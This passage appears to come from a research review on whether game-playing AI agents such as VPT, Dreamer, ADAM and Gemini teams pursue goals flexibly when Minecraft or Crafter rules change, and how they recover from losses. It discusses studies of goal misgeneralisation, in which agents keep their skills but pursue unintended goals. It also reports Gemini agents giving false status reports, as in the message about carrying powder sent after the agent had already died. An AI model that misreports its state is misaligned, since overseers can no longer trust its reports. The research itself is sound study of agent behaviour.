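Over repeated rounds of learning, WALL-E 2.0's average reward in the seven altered worlds rose from 3.6 to 6.7. Skill Library started at the same level and reached 4.5, and IfR finished at 5.5. By the end, WALL-E 2.0's rules corrected 92.3% of a set of predictions that the language model had got wrong. Averaging the earlier Mars results over the same worlds gives 3.6 for the frozen DreamerV3 and 7.9 for the versions trained in each world. WALL-E 2.0 came fairly close to the trained versions after 5,600 steps of play, while they had 1 million.

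Altering dependencies remained the hardest single change. WALL-E 2.0 earned 10.7 with altered terrain, 13.8 with altered survival rules and 6.4 with altered dependencies. With two kinds of change at once it earned between 3.2 and 5.8, and with all three it earned only 1.3. IfR did better in all three worlds with two kinds of change, though by only 0.1 in one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their rules describe single mechanisms well but can't capture more complicated ones.

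Oddly, the survival result is higher than the 9.5 that WALL-E 2.0 earned in ordinary Crafter. A world with changed rules can evidently be easier for some agents than the original. A single score in a changed world is therefore a poor measure of flexibility, and improvement over repeated attempts in the same world is a better one.

The improvement also comes from the whole system, because researchers decided that the agent should make predictions, compare them with results and follow the rules it derived. When Zhou and colleagues removed the action rules and kept only the agent's maps of items and places, reward fell by 34%.

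### ADAM's modified recipes in Minecraft

In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) changed Minecraft's crafting recipes. They removed some dependencies on the way to a diamond and added others, so that what a language model had read about the game was partly wrong.

The agent ADAM finds recipes by experiment. It doesn't receive the names of its actions, so gathering a log is just action "a". It performs an action several times with every item it has discovered so far and records what it loses and gains. GPT-4 then guesses which items the action requires, and ADAM tests the guess by removing one item at a time. GPT-4 might guess that planks require a log and a crafting table. ADAM can't make planks without the log but can make them without the table, so it removes the table from the recipe. If the game were changed so that a stone pickaxe was made from coal, the same procedure would quickly reveal the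 new recipe.

Unlike ordinary players, ADAM can choose its starting inventory for each of these trials, so it doesn't have to find another log after using one up in a test.

Yu and Lu compared ADAM with Voyager, which writes programs to play the game and relies on GPT-4's knowledge of Minecraft. Each agent had three trials of up to 200 steps, where a step is a whole action such as gathering a log. The table shows the average number of steps taken to get each item, with the number of successful trials in brackets.

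| Item | Voyager, ordinary recipes | Voyager, modified | ADAM, ordinary recipes | ADAM, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 8 (3) | 95 (2) | 23 (3) | 28 (3) |
| Stone tool | 10 (3) | 152 (2) | 33 (3) | 52 (3) |
| Iron tool | 27 (3) | Never (0) | 53 (3) | 94 (3) |
| Diamond | 113 (2) | Never (0) | 68 (3) | 109 (2) |

Voyager led early in the ordinary game because it already knew the recipes, and in the modified game that knowledge misled it. But Voyager and ADAM also received different feedback. When Voyager fails to craft something, it normally gets a message listing the missing ingredients, for example that an iron chestplate needs seven more ingots. Yu and Lu kept these messages in the modified game, although the messages may not have matched the new recipes. If a message listed the old ingredients, Voyager had good reason to collect them. ADAM learned from its inventory before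 and after each action, and that information was always accurate.

So the experiment can't separate the effect of Voyager's reliance on old recipes from the effect of misleading messages. A fairer version would tell both agents only that an attempt had failed. The samples are also small. ADAM made an iron tool in all three trials and Voyager in none. If the two were equally capable, all three successes would be ADAM's by chance one time in 20. For the diamond, which ADAM obtained twice and Voyager never did, both successes would be ADAM's by chance one time in five.

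ADAM also had little to unlearn, because it works out the recipes from scratch in either game. Its results show that it can learn unfamiliar rules, but not whether it can abandon rules it already knows. The experimenters could test this by changing a recipe after ADAM has finished its list.

### Wrong recipes and invented recipes

Researchers can create the same mismatch without changing the game by giving the agent a wrong recipe. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* describes DECKARD, an agent that starts with a language model's list of Minecraft recipes. Only 66% of the entries had the right ingredients. DECKARD uses the list to choose what to attempt next, and when it obtains an item, it replaces the guess with what it observed. After a set number of failures on the suggested items, it starts exploring from everything it can already make. Glass was wrongly listed as needing no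 crafting, but DECKARD found the real recipe.

The researchers then added errors to a correct list, such as sand in recipes that don't need it. Even with many errors in its list, DECKARD learned to craft a stone pickaxe faster than a version with no list. This isn't evidence that VPT can revise a plan, because the revision happens in the list. DECKARD's VPT networks only collect the materials the list specifies, under Minecraft's ordinary rules.

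*Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025) includes a prompt for a similar correction by a language model. The prompt contains a failed plan to dig for an iron nugget and the ingredients the model had assumed. Including those ingredients points to the recipe as a possible cause of the failure, which leaves the agent less to diagnose on its own.

Agents can't rely on prior knowledge of Minecraft when the recipes are invented. *Think Once, Act Fast* (Lai, Li and Liu, 2026) uses TextCraft, a text-only crafting game, with items that have meaningless names. In one recipe, two units of A and one of B make one C, so an agent with three As and three Bs has one A, two Bs and one C after crafting. Agents can look the recipes up. The rules are the same in training and testing, but the crafting chains are two to four levels deep in training and five or six in the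 harder test.

StartLux-27B, a model that chooses from a list of possible actions, completed 100% of the shorter tasks and 63% of the longer ones. Its smaller version fell from 86% to 5%, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a general language model in a similar framework, fell from 100% to 82%. So an agent can fail on a long task even when it can read every recipe and none has changed. Experiments with altered rules need a control for this, such as a second group of attempts in which the agent is told the new recipe.

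### Unfamiliar terrain

Minecraft's random worlds already include forests, deserts and swamps, so an agent that succeeds in a new desert may have trained in other deserts. To make a biome unfamiliar, researchers would have to keep it out of training. They could do this for DreamerV3, which learns only from its own play, by ending any training attempt that reaches a desert. For VPT, they would have to find and remove the desert scenes from 70,000 hours of video. None of the experiments in this section kept a Minecraft biome out of training.

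Yu and Lu set tasks whose goals include a place, such as gathering a log near a river. ADAM completed that task in two of three trials. These tasks don't test how an agent copes with a kind of place it has never seen.

Mars tests agents on altered terrain. ReAct's reward fell only slightly, from 7.7 to 7.4, and Skill Library's rose. Both agents receive written descriptions that name each object and give its position, so a tree beside sand is as easy to identify as a tree beside grass. The frozen DreamerV3, which works from images, dropped from 11.5 to 5.3. This suggests that its policy depends on familiar scenery, but Mars's terrain changes can also make ground deadly or block the way, so they don't isolate the effect of unfamiliar scenery.

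A new biome is a weaker test than a new recipe because the technology tree is the same everywhere. It becomes more useful when the usual source of a material is missing. In a treeless area, an agent pursuing the goal of getting wood for a pickaxe could take planks from a village house, while a routine triggered by trees would not start.

### How fast behaviour should change

People also fail at first when rules change. If the recipe for a stone pickaxe changes, a player who has made a hundred of them will try the old cobblestone recipe, and probably try it again after it fails.

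Retrying the old recipe after a failure is sensible. Suppose the player is 99% sure that the old recipe still works, and that a misplaced item makes one in five crafting attempts fail even if it does. If the recipe has changed, every attempt fails. After n failures in a row, the odds that the old recipe still works are 99 × 0.2ⁿ to 1.

| Failures in a row | Probability that the old recipe still works |
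|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 4 | 14% |

The player should start to favour another explanation after three failures. A clumsier player, who fails four attempts in five even with the right recipe, would need 21 failures. So it would be unfair to count a few repetitions against an agent, especially one that often makes crafting mistakes. It is better to measure how quickly the repetitions decline, given how often the agent fails in the ordinary game. An agent that puts cobblestone on the table as often after 50 failures as after one is following a routine.

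Tang and colleagues invited skilled Crafter players to try the seven altered worlds, and after five episodes the players earned rewards of 16 to 18. IfR, which also had five episodes to learn, had average rewards ranging from 0.1 to 8.0. The researchers don't report the players' scores from their first episodes, so we can't tell how much of their lead came from adapting quickly and how much from being better at Crafter to begin with.

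For agents that learn by changing their weights, adaptation speed has to be measured by how much further training they need. One could continue training the DreamerV3 agent from ordinary Crafter in an altered world and count the steps it needs to match an agent trained there from the start. If it needs only a tenth as many steps as the new agent, much of what it learned in ordinary Crafter was general enough to reuse. If it needs more steps than the new agent, its earlier training interfered with its learning.

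### The missing test of VPT and Dreamer

None of these experiments changed Minecraft's rules for a frozen VPT or Dreamer policy, so it is unknown how the policies that found diamonds would respond to a changed recipe. The frozen DreamerV3 in Mars used the same algorithm as the Dreamer agent that found diamonds, but it was a separate network trained on a different game, Crafter. Voyager, ADAM and WALL-E 2.0 depend on language models, so their results can't show how VPT or Dreamer would respond either.

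The experiment looks practical, since Yu and Lu have already modified Minecraft's recipes. DreamerV3 would be the best candidate for the coal pickaxe test. It receives exact item counts, so it could detect that a crafting action had produced nothing, and it has a memory that can store that result. VPT would have a harder time because its short memory might not retain one failure until the next.

Dreamer 4 would almost certainly get stuck because its list of prompts would include a stone pickaxe but not coal, even though it was trained to mine coal. An experimenter could add coal to the list by hand, and the agent might then succeed, but the experimenter, not the agent, would have adapted to the change.

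## Records of play: recovery after losses and deaths

Under Minecraft's normal rules, agents break tools, fall into lava, run out of planks and leave crafting tables behind. After a loss like this, an agent has to return to an earlier step instead of continuing to the next one. For example, if its stone pickaxe breaks when it has only one of the three pieces of iron ore it needs, it must make another pickaxe before it can mine more ore. If it has no sticks left, it may have to climb back to the surface for wood.

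### Retrying, redoing and finding another route

An agent may recover by retrying a failed action, redoing a step whose result it has lost, or reaching the same goal in another way.

Retrying makes sense after a clumsy mistake, such as a click that misses its square, and an agent can do it without knowing what the action is for. The crafting program in *StructAgent* calculates where to move the cursor without looking at the screen, so small errors make it miss the squares. *StructAgent* describes a successful attempt at a wooden pickaxe in which retries made up for missed clicks. But in many failed attempts at iron tools and later items, the agent repeated a single crafting step more than 100 times until it ran out of time.

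To redo a step, the agent has to respond to what is missing. The same paper describes how Optimus-1, an earlier agent driven by a language model, planned a wooden pickaxe without allowing for the planks that the crafting table would use. When it couldn't craft the pickaxe, it made a new plan to chop one more log, turn it into four planks and try again.

Finding another route is the strongest evidence of flexible subgoal pursuit, provided the route is unfamiliar. For instance, an agent without a furnace might look for iron ingots in chests.

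### How a routine can recover

An agent that can see its inventory can redo a lost step without a plan, even though doing so looks like planning. For example, a policy could go down this list at every moment and follow the first row that applies.

| What the agent has | What it does |
|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Digs for diamonds |
| Three iron ingots, two sticks, crafting table | Makes an iron pickaxe |
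| Three pieces of iron ore, furnace, fuel | Smelts the ore |
| Stone pickaxe | Gets iron ore, fuel and a furnace |
| Three cobblestones, two sticks, crafting table | Makes a stone pickaxe |
| Wooden pickaxe | Mines cobblestone |
| None of these | Gathers wood and makes basic tools |

This policy has no memory, and none of its rules connects the wood to the diamond. Yet if its iron pickaxe falls into lava, the first row no longer applies, so the policy moves down the list and starts making another pickaxe. A routine triggered by dark rock and tunnels would keep digging after the same loss. Whether a routine recovers therefore depends on which cues trigger it.

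An agent that follows the list makes mistakes when the usual response to an inventory no longer helps it reach its goal. Suppose the goal is a diamond pickaxe, and the agent loses its iron pickaxe after collecting the three diamonds. It no longer needs an iron pickaxe, but it would make another if it followed the list.

Agents may also have practised recovering from some losses. A stone pickaxe breaks after 131 blocks and an iron one after 250, so an agent that digs for several minutes can easily break one. VPT and DreamerV3 probably had many chances during training to learn a routine for replacing a broken pickaxe.

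### What VPT and Dreamer do after a setback

There is little evidence about recovery in the trained policies. Baker and colleagues list "returning to previously placed objects like crafting tables" among the skills they saw in VPT's best agent. They don't report how often it did this, how far away the tables were, or how often it abandoned one. If a table was still in view, the agent needed only a habit of walking up to tables when it had something to craft. Returning to one that was out of sight would be more impressive, though a tunnel could have led the agent back.

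*StructAgent* describes an agent that sometimes makes a crafting table, opens it, then wanders out of reach. The agent's movements are controlled by STEVE-1, which is built on VPT. The software includes a function for returning to the table, but the developers had disabled the check that would have caught that function's failures.

VPT's attempts continue after the agent dies. Baker and colleagues leave the network's memory intact so that the agent can take the death into account, but they don't report what the agent does next.

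VPT's reward gives the agent little reason to start again after a late death. Suppose the agent dies just after making an iron pickaxe, having already earned every earlier reward. Replacing the lost items earns nothing, so the next reward is for a diamond. If getting one takes another five minutes, or 6,000 actions, VPT's discount factor reduces the diamond's 2.67 points to less than 0.01.

The agent would probably chop wood anyway, because it can't see which rewards it has already earned and its situation looks like the start of a new attempt.

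DreamerV3 never practises starting again after death, because each attempt ends when it dies. Training can teach it to avoid dying, since death cuts off all later reward, but not what to do afterwards. If a researcher let the game continue, the agent's inventory would be empty, but its record of past items would still list everything it had collected. The agent would almost never have seen that combination in training, so a failure to restart could be due to the unfamiliar inputs.

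Practice in imagination prepares Dreamer 4 poorly for recovery. Hafner and colleagues report that the world model stays consistent only over its 9.6-second context, and that items in the imagined inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time. In imagined play, a pickaxe might disappear for no reason and then come back, and a table the agent left ten seconds ago might be gone.

### How far back the policies can remember

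VPT processes play in stretches of 128 frames (6.4 seconds) and uses a cache to carry information from one stretch to the next. The network's attention layers combine information from different frames, and the cache stores their results for earlier frames. This method comes from the language model Transformer-XL. Because the cached results already contain information from still earlier frames, each additional layer can let the network use information from further back.

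Baker and colleagues don't state how much the cache holds. If it holds one previous stretch of 128 frames, VPT's four attention layers could carry information from at least 4 × 128 = 512 frames back, or 25.6 seconds. The limit could be as high as 32 seconds, depending on where the agent is in the current stretch, but the network may retain much less than the design allows. *StructAgent* gives STEVE-1's memory as about six seconds.

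With half a minute of memory, VPT can remember a table just around the corner, but not where it left one before a five-minute search, or where it died if the walk back takes longer than half a minute. Human players often run back for the items they dropped when they died, which stay on the ground for five minutes. VPT could do this only if the place was close or something in view led it there.

Dreamer 4's 9.6-second memory is longer than one of VPT's stretches but probably shorter than the span VPT's cache makes possible. DreamerV3's memory has no fixed cut-off, so it could in principle retain some trace of an early event for the whole attempt. But a useful detail, such as a table's location, would have to survive thousands of updates, and the published Minecraft results don't show that it does.

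An agent with a short memory has less trouble keeping track of tools than of places. It can check its inventory at any time to see that a pickaxe is missing, but the inventory doesn't record where the agent left its furnace.

### Tests that take items away

In some evaluations, agents lose little when they die. *JARVIS-1* (2023), which describes another agent driven by a language model, reports tests in which the agent kept its inventory after death. The researchers also turned off monsters, kept the game in permanent daylight and gave the agent night vision. According to *Project Sid* (2024), a study of large groups of Minecraft agents, Voyager's agents also kept their inventories after death. These settings make crafting easier to measure, but deaths in such tests provide almost no evidence about recovery from loss.

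Zheng and colleagues keep Minecraft's ordinary rule for death in MCU, so an agent that dies loses everything. But most of MCU's tasks are short and supply the materials, so the agent seldom has to repeat a long series of steps.

*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021) describes an earlier RL project with a procedure close to an item-removal experiment. The agent had five minutes to collect whichever of 107 items the researchers requested, then received another request in the same world. An episode lasted up to 30 minutes but ended early if the agent died or failed two requests in a row. The next episode began in a new world, with a 50% chance that the agent would keep its inventory.

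Because chance decided whether the agent kept its items, researchers could compare how it behaved with and without them. But when the agent lost its items, it lost all of them and also moved to a new world, so the half without items resembled an ordinary new game. The researchers used the procedure to speed up training, not to measure recovery, and found that it helped slightly.

### Plan repair in language-model agents

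*MineEvolve* (2026) has some of the most detailed recent measurements of how agents deal with failure. A language model plans the subgoals and STEVE-1 carries them out. After each subgoal, the system records whether it succeeded, what changed in the inventory and the type of any failure. It turns successes into reusable skills and failures into "remedies", which describe a problem and a way to fix it. For example, if the agent can't craft a tool because it has no crafting table, the system adds a step to get or place one. It keeps the completed part of the plan and rewrites only the rest.

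An experiment varied how much information about failures the system used to write its remedies, while keeping the planner and controller the same. On tasks involving iron, redstone, diamonds and armour, the system succeeded in 37.1% of attempts with the full record, 30.0% with a written reflection on the whole attempt, and 27.1% with only a report of success or failure. It also did better with only remedies than with only skills.

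Knowing why something failed evidently helps these agents. But the percentages measure how often agents completed tasks, including on attempts where nothing went seriously wrong, so they aren't recovery rates. To measure recovery, the researchers would have to report how often the agent succeeded after a particular kind of setback, such as losing a tool.

The system's measure of progress has an odd feature that matters for losses. It rates each subgoal by

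p = λ₁ V / (ε₁ + V) + λ₂ D / (ε₂ + D) + λ₃ G

where V is how much the agent's position varied, D is the total change in its inventory and G is progress specific to the task. The λs are weights, and the εs control how quickly the first two terms level off. D adds up the sizes of all the changes, so losing five items counts as much as gaining five. An agent that wandered a long way and dropped its tools could therefore appear to be making progress. Repeated failures also trigger a repair, so the system might still catch the problem, but later than it should.

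### The Gemini agents' 605 deaths

The most extensive record of recovery comes from the four Gemini 4 Argon agents that defeated the Ender Dragon. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* reports that the agents wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times in just over 27 hours, an average of about one death every 11 minutes for each agent.

To reach the dragon, the team needed twelve Eyes of Ender, which open a portal to the dragon's dimension, the End. Each eye requires a powder that players make from rods dropped by certain monsters in another dimension. Bringing back enough powder took more than six hours. One agent burned to death while carrying twelve units of it. A second later, it announced that it was returning with the powder, and a teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. The announcement may have been a message written into the program in advance, since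 another agent gave that explanation for a false report of its own.

The team later nearly lost the finished eyes. An agent called auratian was carrying all twelve when it drowned, eight metres from a teammate called bulicame. Auratian and a third agent sent bulicame the eyes' exact location and the time they would disappear. Bulicame collected all twelve with two and a half minutes to spare, and the team opened the portal 13 hours and 17 minutes into the run.

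The agents went back for the items they had lost, which was a more direct recovery than starting again. They needed to know where the items were and how long they would last, and they got this information from the chat and the game's exact coordinates.

The dragon then killed team members 69 times. At one point the dragon got stuck, and all four agents jumped to their deaths within six minutes. Dead players return to their beds in the ordinary world, and the empty End could then unload and reset the dragon. The agents used death as a step towards their goal, which a fixed response to danger would not have produced.

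The agent auratian realised that crystals were healing the dragon and that the agents could reach them on stacks of dirt. The team spent the next four hours and 40 minutes destroying all ten, and killed the dragon 39 minutes after the last one. Bulicame struck the final blow with 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

Minecraft players know about the crystals and often climb by stacking blocks, so auratian may have recalled both facts from its training data instead of working them out. Either way, the team showed flexible subgoal pursuit when, after hours of unsuccessful fighting, it changed its immediate aim from hitting the dragon to removing the crystals that were healing it.

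The conditions were much easier than VPT's in some respects. Instead of pictures, the agents received text that included the positions of blocks hidden behind rock and details of the dragon's internal state. A software library found paths for them, and they kept shared notes that could outlast any one agent's working memory. They played on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. The paper describes a single run, so it doesn't show how often such a team would succeed. It also mentions an earlier win by a lone Claude Opus 5 agent on Normal difficulty, using 37 high-level tools.

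The run shows that a language model writing programs can recover from repeated losses over more than a day, but it doesn't show how VPT or Dreamer would respond to a loss.

### A controlled test of recovery

A better test would remove one item at a chosen moment and separate what the agent remembers from what it can see. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) uses a similar design for agents that solve visual puzzles on a computer. After an agent failed a puzzle, the researchers restarted it from the same board and either cleared the previous attempt from its memory, kept it, or replaced it with a summary the agent had written. Because the board was the same, differences between the retries had to come from the memory or from chance.

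For VPT, researchers could save the game one minute after the agent makes an iron pickaxe, then delete the pickaxe from the save. They would run the agent from that save many times, half with the policy's memory intact and half with it cleared. Both versions would start with the same surroundings and inventory, including enough iron ore and sticks for a replacement. The researchers would measure how long each took to regain an iron pickaxe.

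If the version with intact memory is faster, it is using something it remembers, such as the location of a table. If it is slower, the memory of digging may be making it continue to dig. If both take equally long, the current picture and inventory are probably enough to guide them, as they are for the policy that follows the list of rules. VPT's memory is short, so any difference should appear early.

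Equal times wouldn't show whether the agent has a goal, because a good planner could also work out what to do from its inventory. The researchers would need to include losses that call for different responses.

| Item removed | Response that serves the end | Response of a routine triggered by the missing item |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe, during the search for diamonds | Make another | Make another |
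| Wooden pickaxe, when the agent has a stone one | Carry on | Make another wooden pickaxe |
| Iron pickaxe, when the agent has the materials for a diamond one | Make the diamond pickaxe | Make another iron pickaxe |

The last case would be difficult for VPT, which seldom makes a diamond pickaxe even when nothing goes wrong, so the researchers would have to compare its results with those from attempts where they removed nothing. They should also sometimes delete a useless item, such as a flower, to check whether the interruption itself disrupts the agent.

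DreamerV3 rarely reaches a diamond, so a stone pickaxe would be a better item to remove than a diamond. Clearing the network's memory would leave the agent's record of past items intact, so the researchers could run the copy with cleared memory twice, once with that record unchanged and once with the lost pickaxe erased from it.

Some attempts will end before the agent replaces the tool. Averaging replacement time over only the successful attempts would overrate an agent that usually keeps digging but occasionally replaces the tool quickly. A fairer measure would be the share of attempts in which the agent regains the tool within, say, five minutes. The researchers would need about 100 attempts with each version, spread over many worlds, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 60%. VPT makes an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of its ten-minute attempts, so collecting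 enough starting points would not be hard.

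## Studies of the networks: is there a represented goal or plan?

Two agents that have lost their iron pickaxes may behave identically, smelting ore and making replacements. One might hold an internal signal for its goal, a new pickaxe, until it has made one, while the other might only register what is in its inventory and react to that. Their behaviour can reveal this difference only in situations that somebody has thought to test. Their activations, the numbers a network computes at each moment, might reveal it more directly.

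### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations. A linear probe gives each possible answer k the score

scoreₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of learned weights, and then picks the answer with the highest score. To look for subgoals in a Minecraft agent, researchers could record its activations over many games, label each moment with the item the agent made next, and check whether a probe can predict the labels in new games.

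A probe that accurately predicts an agent's next subgoal wouldn't show that the agent has that subgoal. An agent with three iron ingots and two sticks beside a crafting table will usually make an iron pickaxe next, so the inventory alone predicts the subgoal label. Comparing the probe with one trained on the raw input shows how much the network adds to that input, but what it adds may have no effect on the agent's actions.

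To find out whether a signal found by a probe affects behaviour, researchers have to change the activations and watch what the agent does. They might add the probe's weights for "bucket" to the activations of an agent that is about to make a pickaxe. If the agent makes a bucket instead, the network uses that signal to choose its actions. Since any large change can disrupt a network, they also need to try random changes of the same size.

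### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

Both steps have worked in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by model-free RL, meaning without a world model.

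The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both kinds of probe could also answer "never". Each probe used only the 32 activations for its own square, yet it did far better than a probe trained on the board itself. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some examples, the path changed when the obvious route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate, though nothing on the board had changed.

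The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer changed | Agent's own route: probe weights | Random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Random weights |
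|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes, used as a control, often diverted the agent, but changes based on the probe weights did so much more reliably. The agent was therefore using the routes that the probes had decoded.

The evidence that the network weighs one route against another relies more on selected examples. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism that could do part of this in a Sokoban network. Some of the network's activations store future pushes, and learned connections extend these into paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values that spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, which lets another path form.

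So a network can learn to plan without a built-in planner. DreamerV3 doesn't use its world model to look ahead when it chooses actions, but its actor network could still contain a plan. Plans are unusually easy to find in Sokoban, though, because the whole board is visible and the network's activations have the same grid layout as the board. In Minecraft, the view turns with the player and most of the route is out of sight. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

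### Subgoal probes in games like Minecraft

Moon, Yeom and colleagues (2023) came closer to the question about Minecraft in *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*. They trained an improved version of PPO on Crafter, then trained a linear probe to predict which of the 22 achievements would come next. The probe was right 44.9% of the time, but its median confidence in the correct answer was only 0.24.

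This is weak evidence that the agent represents a subgoal. The researchers took the test situations from an expert policy's games, so the probe predicted what the expert would achieve next, not what the PPO agent was about to do. Crafter's image also includes the inventory, which reveals a good deal about the next achievement. The researchers also didn't change the activations to test whether the agent's behaviour would change.

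An extra training phase taught the network to give similar internal codes to a situation and the achievement that followed it. Together with two smaller additions, this raised the probe's accuracy to 73.6% and the agent's Crafter score from 15.6% to 21.8%. Information about the next achievement therefore seems to help an agent play, but ordinary RL had taught the network to encode it only weakly.

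Imitation learning can also produce some representation of goals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a transformer that learned to predict goal-directed behaviour in a simple grid world from data without subgoal labels. Linear probes on its deeper layers identified the current subgoal with about 50% accuracy. VPT's foundation model also learned by predicting the actions of purposeful players, so it could contain similar representations.

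The design that would best suit Minecraft is in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a post about an agent in Craftax, another two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The post describes probes for the agent's next achievement, the next items it will gather and craft, and the next square it will interact with, and a plan to use the probes' weights to change the agent's goal. If adding the weights for iron made an agent with no tools collect wood and stone first, that would be good evidence of a goal that organises the earlier steps. If the agent only hit iron ore when it was already next to some, the weights would have controlled only a reaction to nearby ore.

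Nobody appears to have published a subgoal probe for VPT or for a Dreamer agent in Minecraft, or an intervention that changed what such an agent was working towards. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* reports that small parts of DreamerV3's network are enough to store memories and act on them, but it does not study subgoals.

### What VPT's attention and memory do

The most detailed study of a Minecraft agent's internals is by Jucys and colleagues, who examined the RL-trained VPT. Each of VPT's 64 attention heads assigns a weight to every frame in a 6.4-second window and uses those weights to combine information from the frames. The researchers plotted the weights during play and found that the last three or four frames always received a lot of weight. So did certain older frames, such as the one where a block of cobblestone broke or the one where a message announced the stone pickaxe.

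Jucys and colleagues suggest that the agent uses these older frames to identify which part of the task it has reached, though they call this speculative. VPT's cache could in principle carry information for longer than the window. But when the researchers inserted a single picture of the inventory into a recorded episode, its effect on the action probabilities after 6.4 seconds was only about 0.1%.

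One head behaves rather like a signal for a subgoal, showing a distinctive pattern whenever the agent needs its crafting table. It starts just after the previous subtask ends, continues while the agent selects the table, jumps, places it underneath and opens it, and then stops. The pattern might represent the aim of opening the table, or it might just accompany a familiar series of movements. To find out, researchers would have to induce the pattern when the agent doesn't need a table.

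The researchers did try erasing the agent's memory at every step. It then barely managed to chop one log and never crafted anything, so VPT evidently needs its memory even when the current picture shows what to do next. However, it had never played with its memory erased, so the failure doesn't show what the memory normally contains. They also switched off 8,192 attention outputs one at a time in each frame of a 15-second recording, which changed the probability of attacking only when the agent was already uncertain. An earlier study, *Mining the Diamond Miner*, had looked for circuits behind subtasks such as making an iron pickaxe. According to Jucys and colleagues, it identified an attention head with a strong influence on attacking, but the agent completed its tasks just as well without that head.

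A larger change had a clearer effect. The researchers recorded the network's activations in front of a tree and in an empty field, then added three times the difference to the network during play. The agent kept punching the air. When they subtracted the difference instead, the agent didn't punch a tree directly in front of it. So whatever distinguishes the two scenes in the network affects whether the agent attacks. If the change had strengthened a goal of getting wood, the agent would probably have gone looking for a tree. But the change was crude and also destroyed other abilities, so the result doesn't rule out such a goal.

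A simpler experiment is evidence against the agent following a fixed opening routine. The agent began the game with enough logs for a crafting table. In the first episode, it picked them up in the inventory, dropped them and went to chop trees, but the researchers needed over 500 more episodes to see that again. In most of the other episodes, the agent used the logs and continued with the task. It can therefore skip a step whose result it already has, although a policy that only reacts to its inventory would do the same.

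### The villager under the leaves

Jucys and colleagues placed a brown-clothed villager (a computer-controlled character) under some leaves, where a tree's trunk would be, and kept it there with invisible barriers. VPT went up to the villager and punched it. In about 30% of episodes VPT killed the villager, which takes around 20 punches.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "goal misgeneralisation" for an agent that keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. In the best-known example, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

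*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives three criteria for an example of the phenomenon. The system must behave well in training and badly in the new setting, visibly keep its abilities, and act in a way that is close to the best possible for some other goal. The network doesn't have to represent that goal. The villager case meets the first two criteria, since VPT plays well normally and can still approach a target and hit it. The third is harder to judge because it is unclear what the other goal would be. VPT doesn't seem to be trying to kill villagers, because it stopped pursuing them when they were free to run away. A goal of punching things that look like trunks fits better, but an agent that wanted wood and mistook the villager for a tree would do the same thing.

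Several details suggest that the agent mistook the villager for a tree. In one episode, it punched the villager and then checked its inventory, as it normally does after attacking a tree. In another, it stopped punching the villager after a few seconds and chopped the real logs overhead. The researchers' picture of one visual layer shows no clear boundary between the villager and the tree.

VPT may still assign a lower probability to attacking the villager than to attacking a real tree. At close range, its probability of attacking a real tree is often above 99.99%. In a preliminary test, the researchers blocked every attack with a probability below 99%. The agent then left the villager alone and chopped a tree, though it later got stuck trying to dig.

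In other cases, it is also hard to tell whether an agent has the wrong goal or has misidentified its target. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it usually chose the gem. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traced this preference to the colour channel that the network happened to use to detect its target. Changing only the random seed used in training could switch the preference to shape. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) argues more broadly that the known examples conclusively show only goal misgeneralisation in behaviour, which is often hard to distinguish from a failure of ability.

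The better explanation of the villager's death is therefore that VPT mistook the villager for a trunk. A probe could test this by checking whether VPT's activations distinguish the two during the attack. If they clearly do, the case for a wrong goal becomes stronger.

Another example from Langosco and colleagues is a better model for what to look for in Minecraft. An agent was rewarded only for opening chests. Each chest used up a key, and keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, the agent usually collected all of them before opening the remaining chests. It could recognise both objects, but it kept collecting keys after it had enough to open every chest. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measures this by counting the keys an agent carries in levels with at most three reachable chests. Similarly, one could give a Minecraft agent everything it needs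 for a diamond pickaxe and count how many more iron ingots it makes.

### Dreamer 4's model of the game

Researchers know much more about what Dreamer 4's world model captures, because people can play inside it. Hafner and colleagues gave a player a starting picture and a task, such as building a wall, digging a pit or riding a boat. The player used a mouse and keyboard, and the model generated each new frame in response.

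| World model | Tasks completed | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | 14 of 16 | 9.6 seconds |
| Oasis (large) | 5 of 16 | 1.6 seconds |
| Oasis (small) | 0 of 16 | 1.6 seconds |
| Lucid-v1 | 0 of 16 | 1.0 second |

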